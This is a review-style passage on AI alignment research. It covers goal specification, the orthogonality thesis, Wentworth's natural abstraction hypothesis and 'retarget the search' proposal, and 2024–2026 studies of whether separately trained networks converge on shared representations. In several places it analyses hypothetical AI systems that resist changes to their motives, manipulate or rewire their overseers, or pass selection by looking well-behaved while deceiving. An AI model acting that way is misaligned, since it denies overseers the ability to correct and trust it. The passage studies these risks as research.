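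The attribution is second-hand. Omohundro's *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward* (2013) makes the more general case that people must design and deploy autonomous systems very carefully. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* contains a similar idea called motivational scaffolding. According to *Superintelligence 20*, a set of reading-group notes on the book, designers would give the machine temporary values while it learned about the world, then replace them with the values they wanted once its concepts were sophisticated enough.

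With either scheme, the designers would not have to define a paperclip, but they would still have to find the right feature and check which objects it covers. Testing it on ordinary paperclips would not show whether it also covers dozen-atom paperclips. More detailed plans for pointing at a learned concept appeared from 2020 onward.

Kaj Sotala, a research associate at MIRI, hoped that AI systems could acquire human concepts such as well-being and rights, which have no explicit formal definition, by forming concepts the way people do. MIRI's *New paper* summarises his argument that the human brain seems to generate its concepts using a fairly small set of rules, so designers might build AI systems that use similar ones. The Future of Life Institute's *Teaching AI Systems Human Values Through Human-Like Concept Learning* describes a $20,000 grant for Sotala to pursue this with deep learning,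 whose concepts seemed to resemble those that psychologists had documented. A contributor to Edge's *What do you think about machines that think?* (2015) went further with a self-described "possibly outrageous claim", guessing that the more such machines learned, the more recognisably human their thinking would become.

### Whether a clever machine would know what we meant

Other writers thought a very capable machine would hardly need this help. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) attacks scenarios in which an AI with the goal of making people happy puts them on a dopamine drip or keeps them in jars. He argues that most of us would question the sanity of a person who proposed this, so it is odd to attribute the plan to a machine too intelligent for anyone to stop.

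Loosemore takes up an earlier dispute between Yudkowsky and Bill Hibbard, the computer scientist who proposed defining utility over an agent's learned model. Yudkowsky had suggested that a superintelligence whose goal rests on a network trained to recognise smiling faces might fill the galaxy with molecule-sized smiley faces. Hibbard objected that this scenario assumes a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a tiny smiley from a human face. Yudkowsky answered that even with a million training pictures, the simplest boundary around the smiling ones may not exclude every molecular smiley the AI could engineer.

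Hibbard and Yudkowsky were discussing different parts of the machine. The AI as a whole may easily tell the two kinds of face apart even if the classifier that supplies its goal cannot. The AI would then have a good concept of a human face, but its objective would depend on the classifier's cruder one.

Loosemore suggests adding code that checks the AI's goal against what its programmers said they intended. Yudkowsky had called a similar check "an extremely good idea", but warned that an AI maximising its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains. Loosemore asks why an AI that has to consult its programmers before acting would rewire them before asking. His objection is fair if the AI has a rule against acting without approval, but not if its goal is to get as much approval as possible.

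Loosemore mainly objects that these scenarios depend on what he calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. The AI knows that its abstract terms may not refer clearly to anything, that its probabilities may be wrong and that it has to cut its searches short. Yet when the programmers protest that the dopamine drip is a mistake, it treats its own conclusion as final. Loosemore thinks no coherent system could tolerate this contradiction. He expects that such an AI would redesign itself as a "swarm relaxation" system, in which many small elements adjust to one another to satisfy weak constraints, and goals arise from the same process as thoughts. He notes that about seven billion humans already had minds of this kind, while no logic-based machine had come close to general intelligence.

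*Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a reply to Loosemore, denies that the AI needs any such certainty. It argues that the AI would understand from its programmers' protests that they now regarded the goal as a mistake, but would carry on because they had not programmed it to do what they wanted. Rob Bensinger, later at MIRI, had made this point in 2013 against an earlier version of Loosemore's argument. He imagined a genie that understands a wish better than the person making it, but acts on its own values.

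So the AI's knowledge that it is fallible helps only if its goal depends on what the programmers intended. If it wants whatever its owners meant by "paperclip", their complaint is evidence that it has misunderstood its goal. But if it wants objects that match a stored category, it learns from the complaint only that its owners wanted something else.

Loosemore's argument is stronger if limited to some designs. If goals and beliefs use the same mechanisms, as Alexander's biologist believes, a better understanding of happiness might change what the system pursues. But humans, Loosemore's only working example, often understand what other people want from them and still do something else.

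### Motive and timing

Bensinger's reply makes two points, one about motive and one about timing. The first is that an AI can have an excellent concept of what people value without any tendency to promote it. Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* describes a paperclip maximiser that predicts very accurately what humans will say and think about right and wrong, but keeps making paperclips. The concept helps it predict people but plays no part in its goal. Later experiments looked for concepts in trained networks that likewise do not govern behaviour.

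The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom formulated in 2012, holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. Yudkowsky supports it by imagining aliens who offer a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make many, so the reasoning doesn't depend on valuing paperclips for their own sake. The thesis concerns which minds are possible, not which ones people are likely to build. It also allows that some designs can't have some goals, so AIXItl, which can only have goals about its inputs, isn't a counterexample.

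Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that the usual argument for catastrophe uses "intelligence" in two senses. They say an AI would need general intelligence to escape human control, and that in humans this includes the ability to reflect on goals and revise them. But they think the orthogonality thesis holds only for instrumental intelligence, or skill at achieving given goals. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that a paperclip maximiser could reflect on its goal but would usually keep it because, as Bostrom argued in 2003, a new goal would mean fewer paperclips. He allows that this argument would fail if there were moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover and would then feel compelled to follow.

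The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubted that the gap between understanding and motive was a major obstacle. In a passage quoted in *Superintelligence 20*, he argued that an AI good at manipulating people would need to understand their morality, and that it was hard to see the technical difficulty in making it follow that morality. He suggested naming some admirable people, all dead so that the AI couldn't manipulate their preferences, and telling it to avoid anything they would mostly have seriously disapproved of. One reader answered that the AI could rewrite the books about them. Another thought designers could prevent this by making the AI care about the people themselves rather than a stand-in for them. That would tie its objective to the right thing, but Davis's instruction doesn't include a way to do it.

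Programmers have to supply a goal before the machine is intelligent enough to help them write it. Bensinger distinguishes the modest "seed" AI that programmers build from the superintelligence it may later become. They could tell the seed to adopt human values once it understands them, but it would need a criterion for recognising those values, and any mistake in that criterion could carry over to the superintelligence.

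Bostrom presents this as a dilemma, because an unintelligent AI may be unable to represent any value that people care about, while a superintelligent one may resist attempts to change its motives. *Superintelligence 20* considers whether designers could wait to turn a machine on until they had made it clever enough to understand human values. It suggests that they could not, because the machine has to learn about the world by interacting with it, so it must already be running, with some motivation, while its concepts are still poor.

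A system that acquired good concepts before it had a goal to defend would avoid the timing problem, but someone would still have to connect one of those concepts to its goal. Designers who knew how to make that connection could make it too early, while the system's concept of a paperclip still included hairpins. Even if the system later learned to tell them apart, it would keep making hairpins unless its goal referred to the concept as it improved, rather than to the version it had when the designers set the goal.

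## The natural abstraction hypothesis and plans to point at a learned concept, 2020–2024

Building a goal from a machine's learned features works only if those features include something close to the concept its designers have in mind. In blog posts from 2020 onward, John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, developed a reason to expect that they would. His natural abstraction hypothesis is that the physical world itself tends to lead many kinds of mind to the same concepts.

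An abstraction is a summary that drops most of the detail about a system and keeps what matters for certain predictions. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), an interview, Wentworth gives the example of a water bottle. It contains something like $10^{24}$ particles, but six numbers describe its position and orientation, and a few more cover the lid. He divides the hypothesis into three claims:

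- *Abstractability*: for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system contains all the information about it that matters far away.
- *Human compatibility*: these summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.
- *Convergence*: many kinds of mind learn and use roughly the same summaries.

The owners of the paperclip factory need all three claims to be true. If abstractability alone holds, their AI will have compact summaries of its surroundings, but "paperclip" may not be among them. If minds converge on summaries that people don't use, the AI will share its concepts with other AIs but not with its owners.

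### Information at a distance

"Far away" in the hypothesis includes far away in time. In a sealed box of gas, for example, knowing where a molecule and its neighbours are now helps to predict where that molecule will be in a tiny fraction of a second. It doesn't help to predict the state of the gas tomorrow, because every collision magnifies small measurement errors until they make the prediction useless. The number of molecules, the volume of the box and the total energy stay the same, so they are all that anyone can usefully know about tomorrow's gas.

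Nate Soares of MIRI, who independently had a similar idea, explains why this might make different minds agree. Suppose someone asks how fast a particular molecule in a box of gas will be moving tomorrow. A physics student can give a range of likely speeds based on the energy of the gas. A superintelligence can do no better unless it can measure and simulate the whole box almost perfectly. Any mind that can't do that has to base its prediction on the energy, or something equivalent to it. The hope is that "tree" and "window" are messier examples of the same kind of concept.

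Wentworth's *The Telephone Theorem* (2021) generalises the gas example. It is named after the party game in which players whisper a message down a line. If $M_0$ is the original message and $M_n$ is the version after $n$ whispers, the mutual information $I(M_0;M_n)$ is the number of bits that $M_n$ provides about $M_0$. It can never rise as $n$ grows, because each player hears only the previous player, and it can't fall below zero, so it has to level off.

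Information that the players pass on imperfectly tends to disappear. If the message is a single yes or no and each player gets it wrong 10% of the time, the first player's version carries 0.53 bits of information about the original, the fifth player's 0.08, and the tenth player's less than 0.01. But if everyone reliably preserves the length of a longer message, the last player will still know the length.

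The mathematician Leon Lang gives an exact version for messages with finitely many possible values in *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise*. No information about $M_0$ disappears between steps $n$ and $n+1$, so that

$$I(M_n;M_0) = I(M_{n+1};M_0),$$

exactly when there are functions $f_n$ and $f_{n+1}$ such that

$$f_n(M_n) = f_{n+1}(M_{n+1}) \text{ with probability 1}$$

and

$$P(M_0 \mid M_n) = P(M_0 \mid f_n(M_n)),$$

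with the same condition for $n+1$. In other words, some quantity must come through the step unchanged, and it must contain everything the message still reveals about the original. The proof constructs this quantity directly. It takes $f_n(M_n)$ to be the probabilities that a listener who has heard $M_n$ should assign to each possible original. If the next step loses nothing, a listener who hears $M_{n+1}$ will arrive at the same probabilities.

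Wentworth applies this to physics by replacing the players with layers, each of which separates an object from everything further out. For the gas, the layers are snapshots of all the molecules at successive times, and the quantities that stay unchanged are the energy, volume and number of molecules.

Few everyday objects have properties that physics conserves so strictly, but information can also survive through repetition. Wentworth imagines cutting two pieces of string to match the length of a third, throwing the original away, cutting two new pieces to match each of those, and so on. Every cut adds an error with standard deviation $\sigma$. No single piece preserves the length, but after $n$ rounds the error in the average length of all $2^n$ pieces has standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{1-2^{-n}}$, which stays below $\sigma$ however many rounds there are.

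A factory's paperclips resemble these pieces of string because each is an imperfect copy of one design, and you can learn a lot about the rest from a few of them. Wentworth makes a similar point about trees. If the Earth were destroyed and only one tree survived, most of its DNA would predict nothing about anything else, so "tree" would be much less of a natural abstraction. This fits the earlier bit-counting example, in which the category "paperclip" saved no bits until the AI had encountered enough paperclips.

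The theorem proves less than these examples might suggest. One reader commented that the mathematics seemed close to a tautology. It amounts to advice to keep whatever the current message reveals about the original, plus the observation that nobody can go on losing information forever. It gives no method for finding quantities like temperature or pressure in an unfamiliar system. The same reader noted that the theorem is about recovering one fixed original from increasing distances. Someone who wants to predict many distant things from a nearby object may need details that the theorem would let them discard. In *The Lightcone Theorem* (2023), Wentworth proposed a different result as a better foundation.

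### What the hypothesis was meant to buy

If many kinds of mind share their abstractions, researchers who understand the mathematics of abstraction should be able to look inside a neural network and find the abstractions people use. In 2021 Wentworth planned to build an algorithm that would find the natural abstractions in any environment and present them in a standard form. Researchers could then check whether these abstractions matched human concepts and whether trained systems had learned them too.

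Wentworth supports the idea with an argument about babies, who can learn the word "apple" from one or two examples. For images of a million bits, there are $2^{2^{1{,}000{,}000}}$ possible rules for sorting apples from everything else. Identifying the right rule from labels alone would take about $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ labelled images. So babies must already have a strong sense of which categories are worth naming, and natural abstractions would explain where they get it.

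The argument shows that human learners start with strong expectations, but those expectations could come from the human brain as easily as from the world. A machine that learns differently might start with different ones.

Wentworth acknowledges in the interview that optimal behaviour alone doesn't guarantee recognisable concepts. A system could encrypt everything it receives, compute on what looks like noise, and decrypt the answer at the end. He still expects training to favour natural abstractions, because it tends to find strategies that keep working after small changes to the system or its data.

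### Alignment by default

A simulation of every molecule in a forest contains all the information about its trees, but someone who wanted to count them would still need a rule for which molecules make up a tree. Wentworth makes this point in *Alignment By Default* (2020) and applies it to human values, which a molecular simulation of some humans would likewise encode but not represent.

Trained neural networks are more promising, because in many of them a single neuron or direction responds to trees. Wentworth argues that this happens because no real system can track every molecule, so every system has to work with summaries. He gives a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction will develop a similarly simple internal representation of human values. He is less sure about values than about trees, because values are properties of humans rather than objects themselves.

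Designers might train such a network further on data about what people want, but the data can only be a proxy. In the factory, for example, inspectors might approve or reject photographs of the AI's products. The AI could earn their approval by making paperclips or anything that looks like a paperclip in a photograph.

Wentworth thinks training might pick out the right target because the data are noisy. If the inspectors make many random mistakes, the AI's existing concept of a paperclip predicts their verdicts about as well as anything could, and the small advantage of modelling the inspectors themselves gets lost in the noise. The AI would then use its concept of a paperclip as a proxy for the verdicts, which are its designers' proxy for paperclips. But the data must be good enough to favour that concept and too poor to reveal how the inspectors work, and Wentworth warns that there may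 be no amount of noise that satisfies both conditions.

He gives this route a 10–20% chance of working if the network does contain a simple counterpart of human values. Multiplying by his 70% probability that it does gives 7–14%. His overall estimate is about 10%, or perhaps half that in the long run, once AIs have designed their own successors. He was much more confident that the network would contain the concept than that training would tie the objective to it. The main danger he describes is that people working by trial and error will keep the systems that seem to behave well, which selects for systems that look right to them, and nothing in this scenario detects deception.

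### What a value refers to

*Alignment By Default* treats human values as something a network could contain. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), Wentworth asks what it would mean for an AI to pursue the things those values are about.

He models a person as an agent that acts to maximise the expected value of $u(X)$, where $X$ stands for the variables in the person's own model of the world. Most of these are latent variables, such as trees or other people's happiness, which the person infers from what they see and hear. People want $u(X)$ itself to be high, not just their estimate of it, so they care whether a missing friend is living happily even if they will never find out.

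An AI could learn what people want by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. People would give a low rank to a world if they noticed mass graves in the pictures, but in many worlds with mass killings, the pictures would happen not to show any. The AI may then conclude that people want mass killings to stay out of the news. Asking people to rank the AI's actions instead works only if they can predict what those actions will do.

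A deeper difficulty is that some latent variables in a person's model refer to nothing real. A person may want ghosts to be happy, but no fact about the world would satisfy or frustrate that wish. Wentworth defines the pointers problem as finding what, if anything, in the world or in another agent's model corresponds to the latent variables in a person's model. An AI that adopts the person's model will make that person's mistakes, but if it uses a better model, the things the person values may not appear in it. De Blanc addressed a small version of this problem in 2011, but his method required both models to be written out as tables, which nobody can do for a person's model.

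Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that this conflates two problems. He argued that a very capable AI will understand English, so people can identify the right variables in its model by describing what they mean. The remaining problem, which has nothing to do with ghosts, is to make the AI care about those variables. He imagined a long conversation in which a human successfully explains human happiness to an alien, who comes to understand the concept perfectly but still doesn't care whether humans are happy.

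Wentworth replied that the right variables may exist in the AI, but its designers must identify them before they can reward it for the right thing. Another commenter doubted that the AI's concept would match the speaker's. For example, an AI's idea of a fusion power generator might include only the most efficient physics, while the human asking for one takes safety features for granted. A third pointed out that an AI could predict how people react to a word without having a concept that covers the same things. After the release of GPT-4, another reader argued that practical results had made the discussion obsolete, since a robot can now pass the butter when asked.

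Ngo is right that the problem becomes easier once a system has a suitable concept, because its owners then only need a way to refer to it. The butter example shows that ordinary language is good enough for ordinary requests, but it can't show whether the AI's concept agrees with ours in cases nobody has met. For example, an AI that fetches the right box of paperclips may still count a dozen iron atoms as a paperclip.

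### Retargeting the search

In 2022 Wentworth proposed a direct way to connect a learned concept to an AI's behaviour. *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, whose subtitle is "Just Retarget the Search", assumes that researchers have excellent tools for reading a network's internal states. It makes two further assumptions. The first is that some version of the natural abstraction hypothesis holds, so that the AI has a concept of the intended target, such as human values or what the user wants. The second is that training has produced a general-purpose search process inside the AI, meaning a component that takes a goal and looks for ways to achieve it. The designers would then:

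1. find the AI's internal concept of the target;
2. find the search process;
3. rewire the search process so that it takes that concept as its goal.

Alignment researchers often distinguish outer alignment, choosing the right objective, from inner alignment, getting the trained system to pursue it. Wentworth argues that retargeting would eliminate the inner alignment problem, because designers would set the goal directly. They would still have to choose it well, and he doesn't think the method is robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target would be disastrous. He adds that designers might have to build the target from several of the AI's concepts, and would probably have to repeat the retargeting during training, before a half-formed search process could acquire a dangerous goal.

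Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, doubted that there would be a search process to retarget. In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, he called the idea that there would be one a very specific claim about how intelligence works, with little evidence behind it. He also argued that search is less efficient than heuristics (rules of thumb). A system that can perform $10^{15}$ operations can't compare $10^{100}$ plans. It might compare ten or a million, but then most of the intelligence is in how it came up with those plans, and changing the criterion for choosing among them may achieve little.

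Wentworth answered that search and heuristics work together. A* search, a standard method for finding routes, uses an estimate of the remaining distance to decide which path to explore next. In a maze, a program can get this estimate by ignoring the walls and measuring in a straight line. This method can produce an estimate for any destination, so the same search can find a route between any two points. Wentworth expects trained systems to contain many heuristics of this kind, which are specific to an environment but useful for almost any goal in it. These heuristics could include natural abstractions.

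Shah then distinguished two designs. If the whole AI is a search for one fixed goal, training will fill it with shortcuts that suit only that goal. If the search is a tool the AI uses on one subproblem after another, some other part of the AI chooses the subproblems, and that is the part to align. Wentworth meant the second design, and added that the search can call itself. For example, fetching a tool requires a search for a way to reach the shed, which in turn requires a search for a way to open the door. Designers would change only the outermost goal and let the AI set the smaller ones. As evidence that such a process can exist, he listed tasks one colleague had handled in two years, including housing thirteen people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas.

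Shah thought this design was plausible and saw no decisive reason why retargeting it would fail, but expected real systems to rely mostly on habits tuned to their training. Another commenter cited Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with heuristics for judging who is winning. Someone could change its goal to keeping as many pawns as possible, but its heuristics and stored endgame results would then be useless. If the same is true of a retargeted AI, it would pursue its new goal far less skilfully than its old one, and might lose out to AIs that nobody had retargeted. A defender of the proposal thought less skill might be enough, as long as people retargeted all the relevant AIs.

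The colleague's list of tasks only partly supports Wentworth. It shows that a mind, or a language model that follows instructions, can take on almost any goal, but not that this ability sits in one component that a designer could find and rewire. Wentworth falls back on the claim that a system without a retargetable search may not be dangerous. That would follow only if dangerous abilities require such a search, and Shah's picture of a highly tuned system gives some reason to doubt that they do.

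*The Pointer Resolution Problem* (2024) describes another, less obvious way the first assumption can fail. An AI could have concepts that correspond to what people care about but are very fuzzy, because training never required them to be precise. An AI that has only sorted finished stock might have a paperclip concept that works perfectly on the factory floor but leaves it unclear what else counts as a paperclip. A search process with that concept as its goal could exploit the unclear cases.

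In January 2024 Seth Herd, another alignment researcher, grouped retargeting with several similar proposals as "goals selected from learned knowledge". In each, the system first learns about the world, and the designers then choose its goal from what it has learned. One of these proposals, by Steven Byrnes, is for an AI with separate components for modelling the world and judging plans. The designers would see which parts of the world model respond to a phrase such as "human flourishing", then set the judging component to favour plans that activate those parts. Because the design includes a place for the goal, the designers don't have to find a search process that training may not have produced. The approach also deals with the old worry that a machine needs a goal before it is clever enough to understand a good one, as long as the designers can pause training after the concept has formed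 and before the system can resist them. The fuzziness of the concept remains a problem.

### What had been proved by 2023

All these plans depend on the natural abstraction hypothesis, and two detailed reviews of it appeared in March 2023. In *Natural Abstractions*, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner (2023) separate two ideas that people often confused. The *universality hypothesis* is that many minds learn similar abstractions. The *redundant information hypothesis* is that those abstractions can be described mathematically as functions of information that is conserved or stored in many places in the world. Either could be true without the other, so minds might learn similar abstractions for reasons that Wentworth's theorems don't explain.

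They also break universality into smaller claims. One is that most minds choose from the same limited stock of information. Nobody tracks the jiggling of one atom in a gear, but different minds may track the gear's speed, its mass or its temperature. Another is that this stock comes in separate pieces. Otherwise, one mind could track speed and temperature while another tracked only a weighted sum of the two, and different weights would give endless slightly different concepts. An owner who wanted to point at "speed" in the second mind would find no matching concept.

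Chan, Lang and Jenner formally proved several of Wentworth's results, but found that these fell well short of the hypothesis. The theorems mostly concerned infinite limits, whereas real abstractions work over finite distances. They described what information an abstraction contains but not how a mind would store it, so researchers could not use them to work out what to look for in a network. Some central claims had no theorem. Almost two years after Wentworth announced a project to test the hypothesis, nobody had carried out a major test. Existing studies of whether separately trained networks learn the same features had mixed results.

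Wentworth agreed with much of this and admitted he had been "a bit overexcited" in one of the claims they singled out. He defended the lack of polish by saying that he was looking for the right definitions first and saw little point in making the wrong ones rigorous.

Wentworth and the reviewers disagreed about the choice of variables. The same physical system can be described with different sets of variables, and Wentworth's definitions can give different abstractions for different sets. He argued that physics settles the choice, because things interact directly only with their neighbours, so it makes sense to describe the world one small region at a time. The reviewers weren't convinced, because physicists often describe a group of particles by its centre of mass and each particle's distance from it, which is reasonable but doesn't go region by region.

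Soares's review concentrates on the infinite limits. By then Wentworth had a second definition of abstraction, based on redundancy. In a large collection of variables, one variable at a time is erased and guessed again from all the others, over and over. Any information that survives must have been stored in many places at once. For windows, this might be typical widths and tints, which anyone could work out for an erased window from the remaining ones. Wentworth had sketched a proof that, given the surviving information, variables far along an infinite sequence carry no further information about the rest.

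Soares's request for a finite example revealed that the theorem required infinitely many variables, and that results for larger and larger finite collections need not approach the infinite one. The theorem therefore does not apply to windows, since there are only finitely many of them. Soares considered this fatal to the result as it stood, though he thought someone could plausibly repair it and hoped they would. Wentworth later conceded that the finite case was harder than expected. His subsequent work with David Lorell on natural latents was partly an attempt to address it.

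### Whose summary, and of what

Other critics questioned the idea behind the theorems. *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) challenges the expectation that a wide variety of minds will converge on the same abstractions, and cites an earlier essay arguing that natural abstractions depend on the observer.

A comment on Wentworth's 2021 project announcement may give the clearest reason to think so. A summary that keeps everything relevant at a distance doesn't depend on what anyone wants. But that summary may be far too large for any real mind, which then has to discard some of the relevant information, and its goals determine which. Suppose two buyers can record only one fact about each object in a bin. An office supplier will record whether the object is a paperclip, and a scrap dealer will record whether it is steel. Both facts are relevant far from the bin, and neither buyer is mistaken.

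Another commenter on the announcement distinguished between there being many useful abstractions and there being only one natural set. Some cultures have managed without the number zero, and academic fields divide up the same subject in different ways. The commenter was still optimistic, because an AI with enough useful abstractions would probably have ours among them, though people would then need a way to pick them out. This hypothesis is weaker than Wentworth's, but it is roughly what the factory's owners need, since they can tolerate an AI that also has many concepts they lack.

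The hypothesis seems more likely to hold for some concepts than for others. The concept of a tree depends mostly on what trees are like, whereas the concept of justice probably depends on human social instincts, which could have evolved differently. One critic complained in 2024 that defenders of the hypothesis don't count minds that fail to converge as evidence against it. If that is true, it is hard to see what evidence would count against it.

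Another objection is that an abstraction in Wentworth's sense contains only what matters far away, so it leaves out any internal structure that has no effect there. Suppose a fake diamond looks, weighs and scratches exactly like a real one, and nobody will ever cut it open or burn it. The abstraction would count it as a diamond. A paperclip maximiser would have little reason to care about this, since an object that does everything a paperclip does is a paperclip, but Yudkowsky's diamond maximiser is supposed to care about carbon bonds.

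One could reply that no fake is perfect. Diamond burns to carbon dioxide, for example, so its structure affects its surroundings under some conditions, and a mind that considers those conditions will have a concept that separates diamonds from fakes. This reply is less helpful with people. Wentworth writes in *The Pointers Problem* that human values depend on what goes on inside things that look the same, such as whether a smiling face belongs to someone who is happy. If the AI's concept of happiness covers only its outward effects, an AI that maximises happiness could produce those effects without making anyone happy.

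### Wentworth and Yudkowsky

In June 2024 Wentworth tried to identify the main reason Yudkowsky was so much more pessimistic about AI than he was. He guessed that Yudkowsky more or less rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis and expects an AI's internal categories to be alien to ours, at least where it matters. Wentworth wrote that if he expected the same, he would also find a 99% chance of catastrophe reasonable. People would then have no dependable way to tell an AI what they wanted, or to check what it was doing on their behalf.

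Yudkowsky said he would not be surprised to find that an AI had distinct thoughts about electrons, because concepts that serve only to predict the natural world may well match ours. He expected a worse match for concepts about what one can do with things, and the worst for concepts that involve a mind's own workings. For example, an AI might have no concept of "easy to understand", because ease is not a feature of the environment and the AI may not experience effort.

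On this view, "bent steel wire" should carry over to an AI better than "paperclip", which depends partly on what people do with paper. "What the user wants" should carry over worst of the three, but retargeting most needs concepts of that kind. Wentworth had guessed in 2022 that user intention would be easier to express in an AI's internal language than human values would, but neither of them had measurements to settle the matter.

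By the end of 2025, work on Wentworth's plan was still mostly theoretical. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, estimates that one to ten people were working on the subject full-time. Much of the work it lists is mathematical, including the theory of natural latents and Sam Eisenstat's rival theory of concepts, called condensation. Retargeting an AI's search was still one of the aims.

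## Whether separately trained networks arrive at the same concepts, 2022–2026

One part of the natural abstraction hypothesis can be tested by measurement. If many kinds of mind converge on the same summaries of the world, neural networks trained by different people on different data should represent the world in similar ways. Chan, Lang and Jenner reviewed comparisons of such networks in 2023 and found mixed results. Later comparisons have been much larger, but by late 2026 four groups had each drawn a different conclusion from many of the same models.

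### Measuring agreement between two networks

Researchers can't compare two networks number by number. One layer may produce 768 numbers and another 4,096, and the tenth number in one network has no reason to correspond to the tenth in the other. But they can show both networks the same items and compare which items produce similar activity in each. Suppose two very simple networks respond to each item with a single number:

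| | Paperclip | Hairpin | Apple | Pear | Cat | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| Network B | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 | 10 | 11 |

*Nearest-neighbour overlap* is the share of each item's closest neighbours that the two networks have in common. For $n$ items and $k$ neighbours each, it is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)|}{k},$$

where $N_k^A(i)$ is the set of $k$ items closest to item $i$ in network A. With $k=1$, the paperclip's closest neighbour is the hairpin in both networks. The other five items match as well, so the overlap is 1.

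*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) takes every pair of items into account. A researcher shifts each network's numbers so that they average zero, then multiplies the activity for each item by the activity for every other item. This gives a table of similarities for each network, $\bar K_A$ and $\bar K_B$, and

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\langle \bar K_A,\bar K_B\rangle}{\|\bar K_A\|\,\|\bar K_B\|}.$$

The top line multiplies the two tables entry by entry and adds the results. The bottom line rescales the total so that tables with the same proportions score 1. In the example, CKA is only 0.25 because network B puts the animals where network A has the fruit.

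Both scores need to be compared with a baseline. Shuffling the names above network B's numbers at random would give an average of 0.2 on both measures. An overlap of 1 is far above that, but a CKA of 0.25 is barely above it.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed that deep networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They named the hypothesis after Plato's theory that the things we perceive are imperfect copies of ideal forms. On their view, photographs and sentences are both partial records of one world, so a network that models either well enough should form much the same picture of that world.

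Their main test used 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. They gave each image to a vision network and its caption to a language model, then measured how many of the image's ten nearest neighbours in the vision network matched the caption's ten nearest neighbours in the language model. Because nobody knows in advance which layers correspond, they compared every layer of one network with every layer of the other and kept the highest score. Language models that were better at predicting text shared more neighbours with the vision networks, even though they had learned only from text. CKA, another measure of similarity, showed only a weak trend in the same direction.

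The agreement was well above chance but far from complete. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports an overlap of 0.135 for one typical pair, against about 0.01 for random neighbours. At 0.135, an image and its caption shared between one and two of their ten nearest neighbours. The hypothesis depends less on this level of agreement than on its upward trend, and the first major re-examination began with that trend.

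### Correcting for chance

A bigger network can get a higher similarity score without having more in common with the network it is compared to. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two reasons, width and depth. For unrelated networks, the expected CKA grows roughly with the number of dimensions divided by the number of items, and in the test by Huh and colleagues some networks had eight times as many dimensions as there were items. Deeper networks also have more pairs of layers to compare. A network of 24 layers and one of 32 have 768 pairs, and the researcher keeps only the highest score, which is more likely to be high by chance when there are more pairs.

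In February 2026 Gröger and colleagues corrected for both. They gave each image a random caption, repeated the whole comparison including the choice of the best layers, and did this many times. The score that only 5% of these shuffled comparisons exceed becomes the threshold $c$. They then rescaled the real score $s$ to

$$\frac{s-c}{1-c},$$

or to zero if $s$ was below the threshold.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between a language model's capability and its CKA score fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between capability and nearest-neighbour overlap, whose chance level is low and doesn't depend on width, stayed near 0.85. They also found that items had similar sets of neighbours across networks, but the distances between those neighbours differed. They therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis,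 named after Plato's student, that networks converge only on local neighbourhoods.

In October, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argued in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the calibration itself might have removed the trend. The threshold for CKA depends on how many dimensions a network effectively uses, and that number often increases with model size within a family. In a hypothetical case, a small model scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.10, and a large one scores 0.45 with a threshold of 0.25. Their calibrated scores are 0.33 and 0.27, so calibration reverses their order.

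Shi and colleagues found this pattern in real families of language models. They measured each trend as a rank correlation between model size and CKA, so 1 means that every larger model scored higher:

| Family | Trend before calibration | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend remained in Pythia, where the raw score rose faster than the threshold. It disappeared, shrank or reversed in the other three, where the raw score did not rise faster than the threshold.

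Gröger and colleagues could fairly reply that a score rising no faster than chance is not evidence of convergence. But Shi and colleagues also calibrated scores at layers fixed in advance, either the middle or the last, and the trend kept its sign in all four families. Choosing the best layer seems to have made the difference. Shi and colleagues' evidence is thin in places, since they had only three sizes each of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, and three models fall into any particular order one time in six by chance.

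A less prominent but possibly more worrying result concerns how researchers rescale networks' activity before comparing them, which they can do in several ordinary ways. When Shi and colleagues replaced the rescaling that Huh and colleagues had used with a plainer one, the BLOOMZ trends at the middle layer went from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for nearest-neighbour overlap. Even the widely accepted finding can therefore depend on a step that few readers would notice. Whether networks converge globally as they grow is still unresolved.

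### Neighbours in a bigger crowd

In a set of only 1,024 images, the nearest neighbour of a paperclip might be a spoon, and two networks could agree on the spoon just because the set contains nothing closer. Koepke and colleagues tested this in April 2026 by adding more images. In a larger collection, a vision network given a picture of a car may find another car in the same pose, while a language model given the caption finds the same make of car in any pose, so the two neighbours don't match even though both are good.

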